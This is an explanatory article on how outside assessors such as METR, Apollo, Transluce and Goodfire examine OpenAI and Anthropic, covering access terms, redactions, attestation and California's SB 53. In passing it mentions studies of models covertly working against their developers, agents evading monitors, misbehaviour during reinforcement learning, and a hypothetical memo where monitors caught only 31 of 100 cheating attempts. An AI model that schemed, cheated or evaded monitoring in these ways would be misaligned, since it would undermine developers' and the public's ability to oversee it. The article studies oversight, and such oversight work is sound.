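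The day before the announcement, METR had proposed its own terms. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would help employees who are willing to answer questions honestly, but not in front of their managers. The Anthropic terms that Reuters reported do not include such interviews. Earlier that week, Reuters had also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

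### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued it. All four organisations study AI models for safety problems, but their tasks at OpenAI differ a good deal. Zvi quotes the company's descriptions:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
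- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring depends on further agreement.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI applies late in training. The two intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access.
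- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of them.

ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact between the US government and six technology companies in which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge from September, which Zvi took as a sign that the company was retreating from employee-like access. Altman's pledge was broader than the agreements. Von Arx says that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Her count fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention access to researchers for Apollo and Transluce but not for METR or Goodfire. Still, Goodfire could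 hardly help OpenAI's researchers without speaking to them.

The table compares the terms for METR at Anthropic with those for Apollo at OpenAI. Its last column covers an assessment of Anthropic that METR made between August and October under a separate agreement.

| | METR at Anthropic, third tier | Apollo at OpenAI | METR's separate assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only once OpenAI is involved | About 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics |
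| Excluded information | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | A few items that Anthropic considered too sensitive |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Any non-public information |
| Answering a redaction | METR can question it publicly without revealing the content | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions | METR can disclose that it happened and whether findings depended on it |

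In all three cases the company decides the final text, and the assessor's only remedy is to tell readers that something is missing. This works only if the company wants to avoid the embarrassment. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so they probably did.

### One remark under the attestation rule

Unlike the Anthropic terms in the table, Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information based on what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it (which the terms call attestation) or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

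Suppose that on 1 December the OpenAI engineer wants to tell an Apollo assessor that her team skipped the sabotage test on a model that staff already use, because running it would have delayed a release. If OpenAI has approved her for interviews, the assessor can discuss it with her. If it hasn't and she approaches him herself, he must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. That helps an assessor who needs an expert, but does little for an employee who doesn't want the company to know she has something to disclose.

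Suppose the employee is on the list and tells the Apollo assessor that OpenAI skipped the sabotage test. He can't publish her claim. His best next step is to look for the test results, since Apollo has access to selected evaluation results and training records. Finding no results would support her account but not prove it, because another team might have run the test or stored the results elsewhere. He could also run the test on the model, if OpenAI has shared that model. Apollo could then publish how the model behaved, but that wouldn't establish that OpenAI had skipped the test.

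If the records settle the matter, Apollo can report the omission as its own finding without mentioning the engineer. If they don't, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. Asking about a skipped sabotage test on a particular model could expose her, because only three people knew the test had been skipped. Apollo could reduce that risk by asking OpenAI to confirm which safety tests it ran on every model in the assessment, which would cover the skipped test without singling it out.

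If OpenAI then confirms that nobody ran the test, Apollo can publish the fact and attribute it to the company, which is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. A false answer would be risky for OpenAI, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI declines to answer, readers would learn that it had refused to confirm something and how much this mattered to Apollo's conclusions, but not what the engineer said. Even when a finding is confirmed or independently established, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence during redaction.

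Assessors have good reason to check what employees say before publishing it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR judged the polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall work had sped up by a factor of about two.

The attestation rule guards against mistakes, but it also lets the company under examination decide whether some true statements appear. A careful newspaper handles the risk of mistakes by asking for a response and printing it beside the claim. If OpenAI agreed to this arrangement, Apollo could do the same with an employee's account that it found credible but could not prove. OpenAI could then answer the claim publicly but could not keep it out of the report.

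### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November shows how much a company may remove when there are no limits on its redactions. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because AI that greatly accelerates AI development could produce dangerous capabilities with little warning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that the project began well before the embedded-assessor programme and is separate from it. The report therefore does not test the narrower redaction terms in the third tier.

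Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the extensive material Anthropic gave it, which included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of gains in training efficiency, internal surveys, and lines of code written by different teams. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR often and did analysis for it. There were roughly 15 interviews, with a wide scope fixed in advance. The detailed description of what METR had seen was redacted.

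METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, compared with the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR's number was higher because it included models the public had not seen. METR's access therefore produced a figure that no outsider could have calculated from public data.

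METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted the report. It could also disclose whether the findings depended on the removed evidence, which they did.

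METR wrote in its redaction statement, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the hidden evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Because the public could not weigh this evidence, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach a different view, people would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for questions of such importance. METR added a table of the main evidence, showing what it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid.

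METR's uncertainty weakens one of the best arguments for this kind of assessment. Apollo Research argues that an independent party can review sensitive internal material and report only its conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible without revealing the material. This works well when the evidence is clear. If an assessor reports that a log shows a team skipped a test, readers lose little by not seeing the log. But when experts disagree about what the evidence means, reporting only a conclusion hides the disagreement that readers most need to understand. METR did at least report that its team was divided.

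### How the May report differed

Six months earlier, METR could say almost the opposite in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately act against the companies' wishes. The report's redaction statement said that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR had also prepared a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose in the public version, but had no editorial control.

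The difference is probably due to the subject. A competitor gains little from learning that a company's agents could evade its monitors, whereas the causes of faster research are close to being the company's most valuable secret. Earlier work supports this. After METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato listed what the public report left out, such as longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, and wrote that none of it affected the conclusions. In another case, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report and asked more than two dozen questions about the text.

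Readers can't see redacted text, so they can't check an assessor's statement that the redactions were unimportant. METR's assurance of this in May is more believable, though, because in November it acknowledged that some redactions were important.

### SB 53's rule for published safety documents

The terms so far come from contracts. California law governs a different set of redactions, those that frontier developers make in the safety documents they have to publish under SB 53. These are chiefly a large developer's safety framework and the transparency report that must accompany a new model. The developer may redact them only as far as necessary for one of these purposes:

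- to protect its trade secrets;
- to protect its cybersecurity;
- to protect public safety;
- to protect the national security of the United States;
- to comply with federal or state law.

Whichever purpose it relies on, the duties to explain each redaction and to keep the full text for five years still apply.

In the imagined memo, a model's monitors caught only 31 of 100 attempts to cheat. If the developer's transparency report included that figure, the company might remove it on grounds of public safety until it had fixed the weakness, but it would have to tell readers something like "we have withheld a monitoring result that could help people misuse the model". It could not remove the figure merely to avoid embarrassment. The developer applies SB 53's test itself, with no outside check before publication, whereas the European Medicines Agency rules on each commercial redaction before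 a clinical report appears. The developer must keep the full text, however, so the Attorney General could later seek the original in a lawsuit and compare the two versions.

SB 53 did not require METR's November report, so Anthropic's cuts to it did not have to meet the statutory test, and the act did not require anyone to keep the 100-page version. Anthropic's reasons might well have met that test. Yet it seems odd that a company must justify removing a line from its own account of a danger but can remove most of an outsider's evidence on whatever terms the two have agreed.

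SB 53 falls short of METR's practice in one way. It requires a company to describe the kind of material it removed, but not to disclose whether the public conclusions depend on that material. A reader of a transparency report may therefore learn that the company withheld "model details" without knowing whether these are a minor detail or the whole basis for calling the model safe. Legislators could fix this by adding a sentence to the act.

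### Critics of company control

Reporters and researchers criticised OpenAI's programme within a day of its announcement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams, chooses which staff they can speak to and sets different terms for each organisation. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its account of the terms matches other reports.

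Limiting assessors' time can restrict their findings as effectively as redaction, so a company could get a shallow report without removing anything from it. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six in all, Mother Jones reports. There was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output, one of the researchers wrote, was often wrong or missing key details.

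Control over scope has a similar effect. Zvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. If the Preparedness Framework required the test that the engineer's team skipped, no assessor would be responsible for discovering the violation. Transluce is also not allowed to tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

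Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed to a process for assessors to get formal statements about things they have learned informally. Four short pilots are a reasonable start, but the work should continue beyond them. The planned follow-up with Transluce is the only extension with a rough date.

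The assessors' independence is a further worry. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Zvi cites, and Goodfire turned it down. METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Assessors who offend a company could lose the access their work depends on. Some evidence suggests that this has not made METR timid. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents.

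### The companies' reasons

Customer data is the easiest exclusion to defend. People who gave OpenAI or Anthropic their medical questions or source code did not agree to let an outside researcher read them, and an assessor can usually judge a safety test without this data. The exception is an incident that happened while a customer was using the model. In that case, the company could remove names and let the assessor see the rest.

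Security is a more serious difficulty, because each organisation with access to a company's systems gives thieves another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that the organisation limits the danger by accepting most logins only from approved devices and by letting researchers view transcripts only from models they are authorised to see. Such risks justify making assessors work on company laptops inside the company's offices, as Anthropic does, but they are a weaker reason to stop assessors from talking to employees who are already in the building.

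Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy has to be mutual, since an evaluator may need to hide its test questions from the developer to keep the test valid. If OpenAI could read Apollo's sabotage tests in advance, it could train a model to pass them, perhaps without meaning to. Letting the company see everything the assessor does would therefore damage the results, even if both sides were honest.

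Intellectual property causes the hardest disputes. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The November report is the clearest example. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said Anthropic did so because the material was commercially sensitive and because publishing it might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

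The second reason is a good one for the public as well as for Anthropic. If a method has doubled the speed of research, describing it in public would probably help less careful developers use it. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in making the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the cutting the second reason explains. Removing the method but keeping the size of its effect would serve the public reason, so a redaction that removed both might be serving the commercial one.

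A third party could settle that question without publishing anything. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena METR's full report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Congress has that power, but Anthropic would have reason to fear that members might reveal its secrets. As a smaller step, the company and the assessor could name a referee in their contract who is acceptable to both and bound to secrecy. The referee would read the disputed passages and rule within two weeks. Chemical companies are already subject to something stricter in EPA's reviews. A developer might answer that it would show assessors less if it could no longer be sure of the final text. That is a real danger while the arrangement is voluntary. METR's team would have learned much less about Anthropic if the company had feared losing control of what they saw.
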